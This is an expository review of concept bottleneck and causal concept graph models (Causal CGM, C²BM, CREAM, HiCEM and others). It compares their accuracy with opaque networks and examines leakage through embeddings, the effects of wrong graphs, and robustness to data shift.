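Knowing how a model reasons is useful even when its reasoning doesn't match the world. Suppose a model uses gender to predict income, and income to predict the risk of a heart attack. An auditor can find the arrow from gender to income and remove it without knowing what causes heart attacks. Dominici and colleagues add that people may not want a model to reproduce the causal structure of a biased world.

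Their results show how much the learned graph and the GRaSP graph can differ. They built the dSprites data so that an object's shape and horizontal position affect its size. GRaSP recovered this relationship, but the learned graph had an arrow from size to shape. The two models were almost equally accurate. On CelebA, the learned graph had arrows from "heavy makeup" to "attractive" and from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick", while the GRaSP graph had the second arrow reversed.

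These differences affect the answers to what-if questions. Dominici and colleagues took a CelebA photograph and asked what the model would predict if the person wore lipstick. They kept the latent vectors from the photograph, set "wearing lipstick" to true and recomputed its descendants. The predictions changed to "attractive" and "heavy makeup", which fits the rules from the GRaSP graph. The same edit would change neither attribute under the rules from the learned graph, because "wearing lipstick" isn't an ancestor of either one. The answer therefore describes one trained model and isn't evidence of how lipstick affects a person's appearance.

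Dominici and colleagues accept that training on the same data can produce different graphs. They argue that this doesn't matter for their purpose, because there is no single correct way for a model to reason, and people can compare the graphs and choose the one they prefer.

De Felice and colleagues want models to be *causally reliable*, meaning that the structure of a model's reasoning agrees with the causes at work in the world. They object that concept graph models capture only associations and are vulnerable to spurious correlations. They also note that observational data alone can't generally identify a single causal graph. In Checkmark, for example, a graph in which $c$ is the parent of $b$, and $b$ is a parent of $d$, fits the labels equally well. Dominici and colleagues' weaker goal is enough for checking which variables a model uses, but a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment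 would help needs causal reliability.

### What travels along an arrow

In Causal CGM, an arrow from "smiling" to "heavy makeup" carries the mixture $e_j$, not just a yes or no. As in a concept embedding model, this mixture can hold other details of the photograph. The presence vector for "smiling" could, for example, differ between people with and without makeup. Training with true labels doesn't prevent this, because a true label only selects which of the two vectors to pass on.

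In the learned CelebA graph, passing on such information could improve the model's predictions. Dominici and colleagues extracted a rule that predicts "heavy makeup" when the person is smiling and has high cheekbones. Those facts don't establish whether someone is wearing makeup, and the unfolded model ignores the copy of "heavy makeup" that it predicted from the photograph. To do better than the rule, the model needs other information. In the equation for $f_i$, this can come only from the parents' vectors. In the formula for the whole distribution, $v_i$ also depends on its own latent vector $u_i$, which would be a direct path from the photograph. The graph of named variables shows neither kind of information.

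Dominici and colleagues warn that the latent vectors can override the extracted rules in individual cases. The lipstick example looks like one of these cases, provided the example and the rules come from the same trained model. According to the rules from the GRaSP graph, a face is oval if the person is smiling, attractive and wearing lipstick and doesn't have big lips. After the edit, the predictions met all these conditions, but the model still predicted "not oval face".

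Even without hidden information, a graph can leave out how one variable affects another. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) gives the example of a graph in which "pedestrian present" influences "danger in front", but a reader can't tell how.

The vectors also limit what blocking can achieve. Suppose a user wants to stop gender from affecting a decision and fixes all the children of the gender variable. Editing that variable then has a residual effect of 0%. But the fixed children still pass on vectors computed from the photograph, and those vectors may differ between men and women. Two people with identical values for every blocked variable could therefore get different decisions because of their gender. The blocking test can't detect this because it edits a variable inside the model and leaves the photograph unchanged.

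A graph model doesn't have to use embeddings. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.modules.high.models.graph_cbm* describes a linear concept bottleneck over a graph with "no embeddings". Such a model can't pass extra information through embedding vectors, although soft concept scores could still leak some. It also can't use those vectors to make up for missing concepts, as embedding models do.

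## Does the Causal Concept Graph Model match opaque networks?

The Causal Concept Graph Model (Causal CGM) came close to matching an opaque network in its first tests. With a learned graph, it was level on one of four datasets and 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points behind on the other three. These figures average concept accuracy with task-label accuracy, so they don't measure how well the model predicts the label itself.

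Dominici and colleagues write in their abstract that the model can "match the generalisation performance" of opaque ones. In their results section, they more cautiously call its performance "close to" that of opaque networks with equivalent capacity, which describes the numbers better.

### The results

Dominici and colleagues compared Causal CGM with an opaque network, a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) and a concept embedding model (CEM), using five random seeds. They tested Causal CGM with a learned graph and, except on CIFAR-10, with a graph from the discovery algorithm GRaSP. The table gives percent accuracy over the concepts and the task label together.

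| Dataset | Opaque network | CBM | CEM | Causal CGM, graph from GRaSP | Causal CGM, learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmark | 90.15 ± 1.30 | 90.34 ± 0.55 | 89.09 ± 1.98 | 89.43 ± 0.93 | 88.24 ± 1.30 |
| dSprites | 99.53 ± 0.05 | 99.55 ± 0.07 | 99.48 ± 0.07 | 99.40 ± 0.15 | 99.44 ± 0.11 |
| CelebA | 79.55 ± 0.14 | 79.00 ± 0.18 | 79.17 ± 0.26 | 78.42 ± 0.42 | 78.23 ± 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.85 ± 0.03 | 92.17 ± 0.11 | 92.04 ± 0.06 | – | 93.32 ± 0.03 |

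Subtracting each model's accuracy from the opaque network's gives the gaps in percentage points. A negative number means that the concept model did better.

| Dataset | CBM | CEM | Causal CGM, graph from GRaSP | Causal CGM, learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkmark | −0.19 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 1.91 |
| dSprites | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.68 | 2.81 | – | 1.53 |

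Dominici and colleagues suggest "within one percentage point" as an example of competitive performance. Three of the four gaps exceed that with a learned graph, but only the CelebA gap slightly exceeds it with the GRaSP graph.

The paper doesn't define its ± values, so it's unclear how seriously to take the Checkmark gap of 1.91 points. If the values are standard deviations across seeds, the gap is about 2.3 times its standard error, which is borderline with five runs. If they are standard errors, the gap is about equal to its standard error and could easily be chance. The two versions of Causal CGM also differ by 1.19 points on Checkmark, even though the researchers extracted the same graph and rules from both. That difference probably comes from random variation in training, so a gap of a point or two on this dataset isn't good evidence about the effect of graphs.

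The gaps on CelebA and CIFAR-10 are too large to be due to chance on either reading. On CIFAR-10, the graph model's error rate was 6.68%, about 30% higher than the opaque network's 5.15%. It was still the most accurate concept model there, beating the CBM by 1.15 points and the CEM by 1.28. The tie on dSprites is weak evidence of a match, because every model was more than 99% accurate.

The loss term that rewards strong responses to edits doesn't explain the gaps. When Dominici and colleagues removed it, the model with a learned graph scored 99.58% on dSprites, level with the opaque network, but its accuracy fell slightly on Checkmark and CelebA, to 87.86% and 77.42%. Raising the term's weight from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced accuracy on all three datasets (to 85.88% on Checkmark) and also reduced the average effect of an edit.

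All the models used the same learning rate on every dataset, and the CBM and CEM gave concept and task errors equal weight. This keeps the comparison simple, but the best settings for one design may not be the best for another. In 2020, Koh and colleagues chose how much weight to give concept errors separately for each task.

### An average over concepts and label

Most papers report task accuracy and concept accuracy separately. Dominici and colleagues treat the label as one more variable, in keeping with their design, and report what they call label accuracy. With one task label $y$ and $k-1$ concepts, it is

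$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{1}{k}\Big(\text{Acc}(y) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \text{Acc}(c_j)\Big).$$

The opaque baseline also has to predict every variable, so it is a multitask network. This makes the comparison stricter than one with a network trained only on the task.

The average can understate a shortfall on the task label because it divides that shortfall by $k$. If a model predicts the concepts as well as the opaque network but is 10 points worse on the task, the average falls by 2.5 points on Checkmark, which has four variables, and by only 0.8 on CelebA, which has twelve. CelebA's gap of 1.32 points could therefore be a loss of 1.32 points on every attribute or of almost 16 points on the task label alone. The average could also make the model look worse than it is if the model predicts the label well but some unimportant concept badly.

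Dominici and colleagues don't report task accuracy separately for any of the four datasets. Other work shows that measuring it separately matters. De Felice and colleagues did so on CelebA, with "mouth slightly open" as the task label. Their standard bottleneck with a linear label predictor scored 71.07%, compared with 74.97% for an opaque network. The 3.9-point gap is about seven times the CBM's average gap in the table above. The two studies used different task labels and training set-ups, so averaging may not account for all of the difference. Task and concept accuracy can also differ within one model. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the CREAM model's concept accuracy dropped on the CUB bird dataset while its task accuracy remained competitive.

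### Predicting gender from a smile

The rules that Dominici and colleagues extracted from their CelebA models give another reason to want a separate figure. The task label there is gender. In the model with a learned graph, the rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{heavy makeup} &\leftarrow \text{smiling} \wedge \text{high cheekbones},\\
\text{attractive} &\leftarrow \text{heavy makeup},\\
\text{wearing lipstick} &\leftarrow \text{attractive},\\
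\text{male} &\leftarrow \neg\,\text{wearing lipstick} \wedge \neg\,\text{heavy makeup}.
\end{aligned}$$

Under the first three rules, heavy makeup, attractiveness and lipstick are either all true or all false. Substituting these rules into the last one gives a model that classifies everyone as male except people who are smiling and have high cheekbones, so it would classify a woman with a neutral expression as male.

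With the GRaSP graph, the rules reduce to a more plausible one, that a person is male if they aren't wearing lipstick. Yet the two models' average accuracies differ by only 0.19 points. Either the vectors passed along the arrows correct most of the first model's mistakes about gender, or those mistakes have little effect on the average. The printed rules leave out the latent information in those vectors, so we can't tell from the rules which explanation is right.

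Several other attributes are never true under these rules. The learned graph fixes "mouth slightly open", "oval face" and "makeup" at false. Its rule for "female model" can't be satisfied either, because three of the four alternatives require makeup and the fourth requires big lips without a smile, while the rule for big lips requires a smile. A model that always predicts false is correct whenever the attribute is absent, so it can be fairly accurate on a rare attribute without recognising it. Computing accuracy separately for faces with and without each attribute would reveal this.

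### What the CIFAR-10 gap measures

CIFAR-10 has the opposite problem because it has many concepts and only one label. Dominici and colleagues generated the concepts automatically with the label-free method, and their plot of corrections runs to about 140. If the class counts as one more variable, getting every class wrong instead of every class right would lower the score by only about 0.7 points. Most of Causal CGM's 1.53-point gap must therefore come from the concepts, so the result gives almost no information about how well the model classifies images.

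The same arithmetic makes the graph model's lead over the CBM and CEM harder to interpret. Both models predict concepts directly from the image, as the opaque network does, and the bottleneck restricts only how they predict the class. Yet they scored 2.7 to 2.8 points lower on an average made up almost entirely of concept scores. The bottleneck can't directly cause a loss of that size. More likely, joint training made their concept predictions less accurate, or their concept predictors had less capacity. Causal CGM may have done better because it predicts related concepts from one another, such as "dock" from "port", but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

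Accuracy here also means agreement with labels from a vision-language model. The experiments by Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that such labels can be systematically wrong.

### What happens when concepts are missing?

Dominici and colleagues also tested what happens when the annotated concepts leave out something the label depends on. They used a synthetic benchmark of numerical tables by Marcinkevičs and colleagues, with 10, 30, 60 or 100 concepts, and withheld none, 10%, 50% or 90% of the relevant ones.

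The standard CBM became less accurate as more concepts disappeared, but the opaque network, the CEM and Causal CGM did not. In a related test with one unfolding step, Causal CGM's accuracy was as follows:

| Relevant concepts withheld | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.00 ± 0.14 |
| 10% | 83.70 ± 1.10 |
| 50% | 84.49 ± 0.57 |
| 90% | 85.51 ± 0.16 |

The model was as accurate with a tenth of the relevant concepts as with all of them. It's unclear whether the reported accuracy covers only the task, because the paper labels the main plot "task accuracy" on its axis and "label accuracy" in its caption. If it also covers the concepts, withholding some of them changes which variables are averaged.

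The graph probably doesn't explain the model's resilience, because the CEM, which has embeddings but no graph between its concepts, held up equally well. Dominici and colleagues also credit the embeddings. If each arrow carried only a yes or no, the label could depend only on the values of its parents, and no arrangement of arrows could recover information missing from all the concepts.

An embedding can get around this. In the two-coin example, suppose the graph has a single arrow, from the annotated coin $c$ to the label. If the presence vector for $c$ is $(0, 1)$ when the unannotated coin $h$ shows heads and $(1, 0)$ when it shows tails, the model can read $h$ from the vector and always predict the label correctly. The graph would still show the label depending on $c$ alone.

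Modelling the connections between concepts evidently isn't enough to make up for missing concepts. In *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, Causal CGM kept its task accuracy in digit addition whatever the size of the concept set, while a stochastic bottleneck, which models the correlations between concepts without using embeddings, did not. Similarly, when Marcou and colleagues used only nine concepts for animal photographs, their stochastic bottleneck without residual units did far worse than a CEM.

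Embeddings may not be a reliable substitute for a missing concept either. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CEM to classify synthetic robots without including foot shape among its concepts, then tested it on robots with unfamiliar types of feet. A probe trained on the embeddings of those robots recovered their foot shape with 99% accuracy, so the embeddings contained the information. But a probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, and the label predictor, which was also trained only on familiar feet, made little use of the information. Causal CGM builds its embeddings in much the same way, so it could have the same weakness. The tests with withheld concepts weren't designed to detect it.

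### Can the model handle larger graphs?

A graph with $k$ variables has $k(k-1)$ possible arrows, which is 12 for Checkmark, 132 for the CelebA task and 9,900 for 100 variables. The time needed for the second predictions also grows quadratically with $k$ in training and, in the worst case, at test time. The number of parameters in that part of the model grows only linearly.

Dominici and colleagues call this a small sacrifice for the added transparency. In tests with 10 to 100 concepts, Causal CGM took slightly longer to train and run than the other models. It had about as many parameters as they did, because most of the parameters are in the encoder. They expect the relative overhead to shrink with a large encoder such as a vision-language model, but they didn't have time to train one.

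Their quadratic estimate covers only the second predictions. Computing the penalty on loops also requires raising a $k \times k$ matrix to the power $k$. With ordinary matrix multiplication, each product takes about $k^3$ steps, and repeated squaring requires roughly $\log_2 k$ products. This takes little compute for a hundred variables, but the compute grows faster with $k$ than it does for the rest of the model.

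*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* found Causal CGM too slow for the CUB dataset because of its slow graph operations. This could be consistent with the measurements at 100 concepts, even though CUB models usually have only 112. If each of the 200 species is a separate yes-or-no variable, the graph has 312 variables and about 97,000 possible arrows, ten times as many as in the largest of those measurements. The label-free ImageNet model's 4,505 concepts would allow about 20 million arrows, even without the classes. A fixed, sparse graph would avoid most of this computation, but someone would have to supply it, and GRaSP was already too slow for CIFAR-10.

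The four datasets are a narrow basis for a general claim. Checkmark's input is three numbers, dSprites has simple shapes in two colours, and the CelebA task uses a dozen attributes. Only CIFAR-10 has a large set of concepts, and there the average barely reflects performance on the task. The experiments didn't include the knee x-rays, the CUB birds or ImageNet, so they don't show whether a graph would narrow the gaps between other concept models and opaque networks on harder images.

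## Do other models with structured concepts confirm the result?

Other models with structured concepts mostly confirm the result. Several come within about two percentage points of an opaque network on most datasets, but the connections between concepts rarely explain why. The models that come this close usually also use information outside the named concepts to predict the label, and models without connected concepts that do the same are about as accurate.

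### A causal graph with weights that change for each input

The causally reliable concept bottleneck model (C²BM) of De Felice and colleagues computes a latent vector $u_i$ for each variable and works down the graph from the roots, as Causal CGM does. The main difference is that an arrow carries only the parent's score instead of an embedding. The model predicts each variable below the roots from a weighted sum:

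$$v_i = \sum_{j \in \text{pa}(i)} \theta_{ij}(x)\,v_j, \qquad \theta_i(x) = r_i(u_i).$$

Here $r_i$ is a second network, called a hypernetwork, that sets new weights for every input. A reader can see the weights for a particular patient and check the sum.

To build a graph that matches real-world causes, De Felice and colleagues first run GES, a causal discovery algorithm that leaves a link undirected when the data don't determine its direction. They then give a language model retrieved documents and use it to orient or delete each undirected link. They ask the model each question ten times and take the most common answer.

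The tests used synthetic data with known graphs. On Sachs, a network of protein signals with 17 true arrows, the language model reduced mistaken arrows from 17 to 7. On Hailfinder, a weather network with 66 arrows, it corrected none of the 22 mistakes. A language model without GES did much worse, making 543 mistakes on Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, where GES alone made 13.

De Felice and colleagues also prove that C²BM is a universal approximator for any graph, meaning that it can approximate any function from the input to any variable as closely as desired. A root variable is the output of a neural network. If a variable has one parent, the hypernetwork can output a weight that turns the parent's score into the desired value. If it has several parents, the hypernetwork can set all but one of the weights to zero. Repeating this argument down the graph covers every variable. The proof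 has a small gap, because no weight can turn a parent's score of exactly 0 into anything else, but this should rarely matter in practice.

Suppose that bronchitis is the only parent of breathlessness, and that two patients both have a bronchitis score of 2. A weight of −1.5 gives the first patient a breathlessness score of −3, and a weight of 2 gives the second a score of 4. The patients have the same bronchitis score but opposite predictions because their latent vectors set different weights. The graph therefore limits only which variables an edit can affect, not how the label can depend on the input.

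The weights may not make causal sense. In an example from De Felice and colleagues, bronchitis has a positive weight for predicting breathlessness, but "tuberculosis or lung cancer" has a larger negative weight, so the model predicts no breathlessness. Both tuberculosis and lung cancer can cause breathlessness, so the arrow is correct but its weight should be positive.

### Correlations, latent graphs and expert knowledge

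The stochastic concept bottleneck model, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the same as the residual model described earlier, but has no unnamed units. Its structure is a set of correlations between concepts, with no arrows.

Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, learn a graph that is the same for every image. At each of three layers, a concept's score becomes a mixture of its own score and those of its neighbours:

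$$\tilde{c}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}^{(l)}\,\tilde{c}^{(l-1)}\big),$$

where $\hat{A}^{(l)}$ is the layer's learned matrix of connections after adding a link from each concept to itself and rescaling, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Suppose "fur" scores 1, "whiskers" scores 0, and the link between them has a weight of 1. Before the nonlinear function, both new scores are 0.5. The mixing can fill in a concept that the model missed, but it can also raise the score of one that isn't in the picture.

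Xu and colleagues suspect that bottlenecks lose accuracy partly because a list of concept scores holds less information than the image features, on which a linear classifier reaches 81.19% accuracy for the CUB birds. To address this, they add a loss that is lower when concept scores match their own image better than other images. This should help the label predictor, but any detail that distinguishes the image can lower the loss, even if it isn't one of the named concepts, so some of the improvement may be leakage.

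In CREAM, the model from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, an expert decides which concepts may influence each other and which may influence each class. The model deletes all other connections. It can also treat concepts as mutually exclusive, so that a bird's tail has only one colour. A concept's score depends on its own latent vector and those of its parents, not on the parents' predicted values.

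CREAM also has an optional side channel that supplies one extra number per class. Training randomly switches off the whole channel, often 80% of the time, which encourages the model to use the concepts when they are sufficient. The paper recommends that the concepts account for more than half of the model's predictive power, measured by a method based on Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among its contributors.

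### Hierarchies of concepts and classes

The Concept Memory Reasoner selects a rule to predict the label. The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), from *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, extends this approach to the concepts. It predicts the root concepts directly from the input. For every other concept, a neural network chooses one of several learned rules, and the model applies it to the yes-or-no values of the parent concepts.

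H-CMR is also a universal classifier if each concept has at least two rules. For example, suppose the two rules for "danger in front" are "there is a pedestrian" and "there is no pedestrian". Exactly one of them is true of any picture, so the network can produce either answer by choosing which rule to use.

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, use a sparse autoencoder to look for finer concepts inside a trained concept embedding model. For example, it might split the vectors for "contains vegetables" into groups that correspond to onions and carrots. Their hierarchical model (HiCEM) then learns these sub-concepts and builds the parent concept's presence vector as a weighted sum of the sub-concepts' vectors. In a 20-person study, participants agreed 55% of the time that an ImageNet picture showed the sub-concept assigned to it, compared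 with 1% for random pictures.

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) arranges the classes in a tree instead of connecting the concepts. It clusters the classes by their average CLIP vectors and gives each branching point its own short list of concepts, with no side channel. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, apart from a learned correction for each class. If a picture has a 0.95 probability of showing an animal, 0.8 of showing a domesticated one given that it is an animal, and 0.9 of showing a cat given both, the uncorrected probability of "cat" is $0.95 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 0.68$. Vehicle concepts are not used on this path.

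### How accurate are they?

The table gives task accuracy in percent. Each model's figures come from the paper that introduced it, except those for Causal CGM, which come from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*. The last column refers to the model named in the first column. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Model | Task | Opaque network | Plain CBM | Stochastic CBM | Structured model |
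|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C²BM | Asia (breathlessness) | 71.0 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 71.4 |
| C²BM | Sachs (protein level) | 65.8 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 65.3 |
| C²BM | Insurance (property cost) | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| C²BM | Alarm (blood pressure) | 62.8 | 62.7 | 63.4 | 62.5 |
| C²BM | Hailfinder (forecast) | 72.0 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| C²BM | Coloured digits (odd or even) | 91.2 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
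| C²BM | CelebA (mouth slightly open) | 75.0 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| C²BM | CUB ("survival") | 60.3 | 56.8 | 59.9 | 58.1 |
| C²BM | Chest x-rays (collapsed lung) | 80.0 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 80.5 |
| C²BM | Asia, one concept | 71.0 | 56.0 | 61.8 | 70.8 |
| C²BM | Alarm, six concepts | 62.8 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 60.5 |
| CREAM | Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 92.7 | 91.2 | 57.7 | 92.4 |
| CREAM | Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 92.7 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
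| CREAM | CUB (species) | 74.9 | 73.8 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| CREAM | CelebA (smiling) | 78.5 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 80.9 |
| Causal CGM, given graph | Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 92.7 | 91.2 | 57.7 | 90.7 |
| Causal CGM, given graph | Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 92.7 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| Causal CGM, given graph | CelebA (smiling) | 78.5 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 81.5 |
| Causal CGM, discovered graph | Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 92.7 | 91.2 | 57.7 | 68.8 |
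| Causal CGM, discovered graph | Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 92.7 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 67.9 |
| Causal CGM, discovered graph | CelebA (smiling) | 78.5 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| HiCEM | Adding handwritten digits | 94 | 23 | – | 92 |
| HiCEM | Synthetic shapes | 89 | 78 | – | 87 |
| HiCEM | CUB (species) | 80 | 65 | – | 74 |
| HiCEM | AwA2 (animals) | 98 | 97 | – | 98 |
| HiCEM | Synthetic kitchens | 67 | 66 | – | 65 |
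| HiCEM | ImageNet (one run) | 77 | 77 | – | 78 |
| Concept flow | CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 90.9 | – | 91.6 |
| Concept flow | CIFAR-100 | 77.5 | 71.0 | – | 72.3 |
| Concept flow | UCF-101 (human actions) | 95.0 | 84.6 | – | 84.6 |
| Concept flow | CUB (species) | 71.7 | 65.1 | – | 65.7 |
| Concept flow | Tiny ImageNet | 75.3 | 69.9 | – | 70.8 |
| Graph CBM | Average of eight image datasets | – | baseline | – | about 1–2% above baseline |
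| H-CMR | Adding handwritten digits, varying the number of concepts | none run | less accurate with few concepts | less accurate with few concepts | accurate throughout |

C²BM is within half a point of the opaque network on six of the nine tasks with full concept sets, ahead on two and 2.2 points behind on one. CREAM is 0.3 to 2.0 points behind on three tasks and ahead on CelebA, so its paper's claim that CREAM outperforms opaque models is overstated. The concept flow models score 3 to 10 points lower than a linear classifier on the same image features.

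These figures cover only the task label, unlike the average reported in the first tests of Causal CGM. De Felice and colleagues also average the scores for the label and the concepts, and compare the result with an opaque network that predicts both. On this measure, the plain bottleneck's gap on CelebA shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.3.

### When does structure raise accuracy?

Structured models gain most over a plain bottleneck when the concepts are incomplete. On the five synthetic networks with all their variables, the plain bottleneck was already within half a point of the opaque network. De Felice and colleagues made the inputs by encoding the variables' values and adding noise, so the concepts left out little useful information. On the coloured digits, every concept model beat the opaque network by at least two points, probably because the opaque network was trained only on the task label.

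The results are very different when concepts are missing. With smoking as its only concept, C²BM predicted breathlessness with 70.8% accuracy, almost the same as the opaque network and 15 points above the plain bottleneck. A graph with one concept has almost no structure to exploit, so the extra information must have come through the weights, which the universal approximation proof shows is possible.

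A concept embedding model, which has no graph, did about as well. On the two tasks with deleted concepts, CelebA and the chest x-rays, it stayed within 1.3 points of C²BM. The stochastic model, which cannot use information outside the named concepts, was less accurate than both on all four tasks.

Hill and colleagues found much the same with hierarchies. Their hierarchical model, HiCEM, was far more accurate than a plain bottleneck at adding digits, but an ordinary concept embedding model matched HiCEM on that task and either matched it or did up to two points better on the other five datasets. When they gave an ordinary embedding model the same sub-concepts without the hierarchy, it scored 79% on CUB, while HiCEM scored 74%. The sub-concepts allow more detailed explanations, but arranging them in a hierarchy did not improve accuracy.

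Connections between concepts can also help when the concepts are complete but hard to recognise. On the modified CUB task, fixed rules determine "survival" from attributes such as beak shape and tail pattern, so the true concepts contain all the information needed to predict it. The stochastic model recovered most of the plain bottleneck's loss on this task and beat a nonlinear version of that bottleneck by 3.7 points. This could be a real example of the wing and tail problem, where predicting concepts separately discards information about how they occur together.

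Correct knowledge can also make up for scarce labels. In a digit-addition experiment, H-CMR was given rules that defined 18 concepts in terms of ten others. A label for any of the 18 could then help train the ten. Concept accuracy stayed high with only a fraction of the concept labels, whereas the model needed many more without the rules.

### When does structure cost accuracy?

Structure reduces accuracy when it blocks information that a plain bottleneck was leaking. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. With eight broad concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes", even the true concept values allow only 60% accuracy, because T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops. The plain bottleneck scored 91.2%, so its concept scores must have carried much extra information. CREAM scored 57.1% without its side channel.

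*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* traces this drop to particular restrictions. Limiting which concepts could influence one another left accuracy at 90.3%, but also treating some concepts as mutually exclusive lowered it to 67.6%. Limiting which concepts each class could use lowered it to about 57% in every case. The paper concludes that this last restriction prevents leakage. It did in these experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to, because a single "tops" score could still distinguish three garments by its value, just as scores of 0.6 and 0.9 distinguished the two coins.

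Turning on the side channel raised CREAM's accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%. The 35-point difference directly measures how much the model relies on unnamed information for this task. Adding three concepts for the seasons completed the concept set, and CREAM then scored 92.3% without the side channel and 92.4% with it. A structured model without a side channel can therefore be about as accurate as one with it when the concepts are complete and easy to recognise.

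Concept flow models lose accuracy for a different reason. When Wang and Paschke removed the concepts and let each branching point use all the image features, the tree was within 0.1 to 0.8 points of a linear classifier, so nearly all of the gap comes from reducing the features to a short list of concepts. With a fixed total number of concepts, deeper trees were less accurate because each branching point had fewer concepts.

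The tree makes the concepts' meaning matter more. On CIFAR-10, replacing 60 relevant concepts with random dictionary phrases lowered the tree's accuracy by 15 points, from 91.6% to 76.5%. The same change lowered the plain bottleneck's accuracy by less than two points. Each class used about 7 concepts in the tree, compared with 58 in the plain bottleneck. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the tree still reached 62% and 65% accuracy with random phrases, so it only partly solves the problem.

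### New tests of Causal CGM

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* provides the best independent check on Causal CGM and reports task accuracy separately. With a graph supplied by the researchers, Causal CGM scored 2.0 and 2.3 points below the opaque network on the two versions of Fashion-MNIST and 3.0 points above it on CelebA. These results broadly support the earlier finding that Causal CGM comes close to opaque networks. Its lead on CelebA is probably partly due to the concept labels, because a plain bottleneck also beat the opaque network there.

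Causal CGM fell 24 to 25 points behind on Fashion-MNIST when it had to discover the graph itself. The results also varied widely between runs, with a spread of 14.7 points on the eight-concept version and 7.4 on the other. Concept accuracy dropped from about 98% with the supplied graph to 90% with the discovered one. On CelebA, the discovered graph worked as well as the supplied one.

The failure may reflect the settings as well as the design. The researchers tuned CREAM for each dataset but ran the other models with their originally proposed configurations. Fashion-MNIST's classes are mutually exclusive, as are many of its concepts, and Causal CGM has no special way to represent this. Still, a model that works well only with a supplied graph would be less useful than the first tests suggested. Causal CGM also took 8 to 20 times as long to train as a plain bottleneck on Fashion-MNIST and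 about twice as long on CelebA.

C²BM had mixed results in the same tests. It was within 0.7 points of the opaque network on both versions of Fashion-MNIST, but on CelebA it scored 76.2%, 2.3 points below the opaque network and 3.1 below a plain bottleneck. In its own paper, C²BM beat the plain bottleneck on CelebA by 3.7 points with a different label and set of attributes, so its advantage evidently depends on the task, even when the photographs are the same.

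H-CMR's researchers tested Causal CGM on digit addition, as described in the previous section, but without an opaque baseline, so the test can't show whether the model matched one. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) reimplements Causal CGM and C²BM for training data held in several places, using a graph combined from those sources. When someone adds a concept, the models keep the parts that the change doesn't affect.

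### Does a wrong graph reduce accuracy?

A wrong graph has very little effect on C²BM's accuracy. De Felice and colleagues randomly reversed, added or removed between 5% and 100% of the arrows. Raising the share from 5% to 100% lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on Asia and Hailfinder and by half a point or less on Sachs, Insurance and Alarm. Most of these differences are within the uncertainty of the results. Connecting every concept directly to the label, as in a plain bottleneck, also had little effect.

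De Felice and colleagues present this as robustness, which is accurate as far as predictive accuracy goes. The result is expected from the proof, because the hypernetwork can compensate for almost any graph. But the test was easy, since a plain bottleneck with no graph between its concepts already matched the opaque network on these five datasets. Damaging the graph on CelebA or the chest x-rays, where concepts are missing, would have been more informative.

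A wrong structure matters more when all the model's information must pass through it. Wang and Paschke grouped classes at random instead of by similarity, so a branching point might have to separate cats and lorries from dogs and ships. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100, 3.9 on UCF-101, 5.4 on CUB and 10.9 on Tiny ImageNet. The drops were largest on CUB and Tiny ImageNet, which have 200 classes each.

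Causal CGM has embeddings that could in principle compensate for a bad graph, yet it lost more than 20 points on Fashion-MNIST when it had to discover the graph itself. Besides wrong arrows, unstable training may have contributed to the drop, since learning the graph and the predictions together can make training unstable. Damaging a fixed graph, as De Felice and colleagues did, would separate the two explanations.

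The more easily a model can compensate for a wrong graph, the less we can infer from its accuracy about whether the graph is right. A C²BM with every arrow altered can predict breathlessness about as well as one with the correct arrows, but its predictions of what would change if the patient stopped smoking may be quite different.

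## Do concept-based models hold up better when the data shift?

Concept-based models usually don't hold up better than opaque networks when the data shift. They did in the first test, in 2020, which changed only the backgrounds of bird images. In most later comparisons where both kinds of model used the same image features, the concept-based models lost more accuracy. A shift can also distort the extra information that some models carry in concept embeddings or side channels, and correcting the concepts doesn't remove that distortion.

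### When should a bottleneck help?

Suppose a hospital trains a knee model on x-rays from one machine and then buys another that produces darker images. A bone spur is still a bone spur, and it still raises the grade. A bottleneck should cope with this change if the concept predictor stays accurate on the darker images and the concepts keep the same relation to the label:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid c) = p_{\text{train}}(y \mid c).$$

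The label predictor then receives the same kind of input as before. But the concept predictor is a neural network that takes pixels as input. If dark images happened to come from sicker patients in the training data, the concept predictor could learn to treat darkness as evidence of a bone spur, just as an opaque network could treat it as evidence of a high grade.
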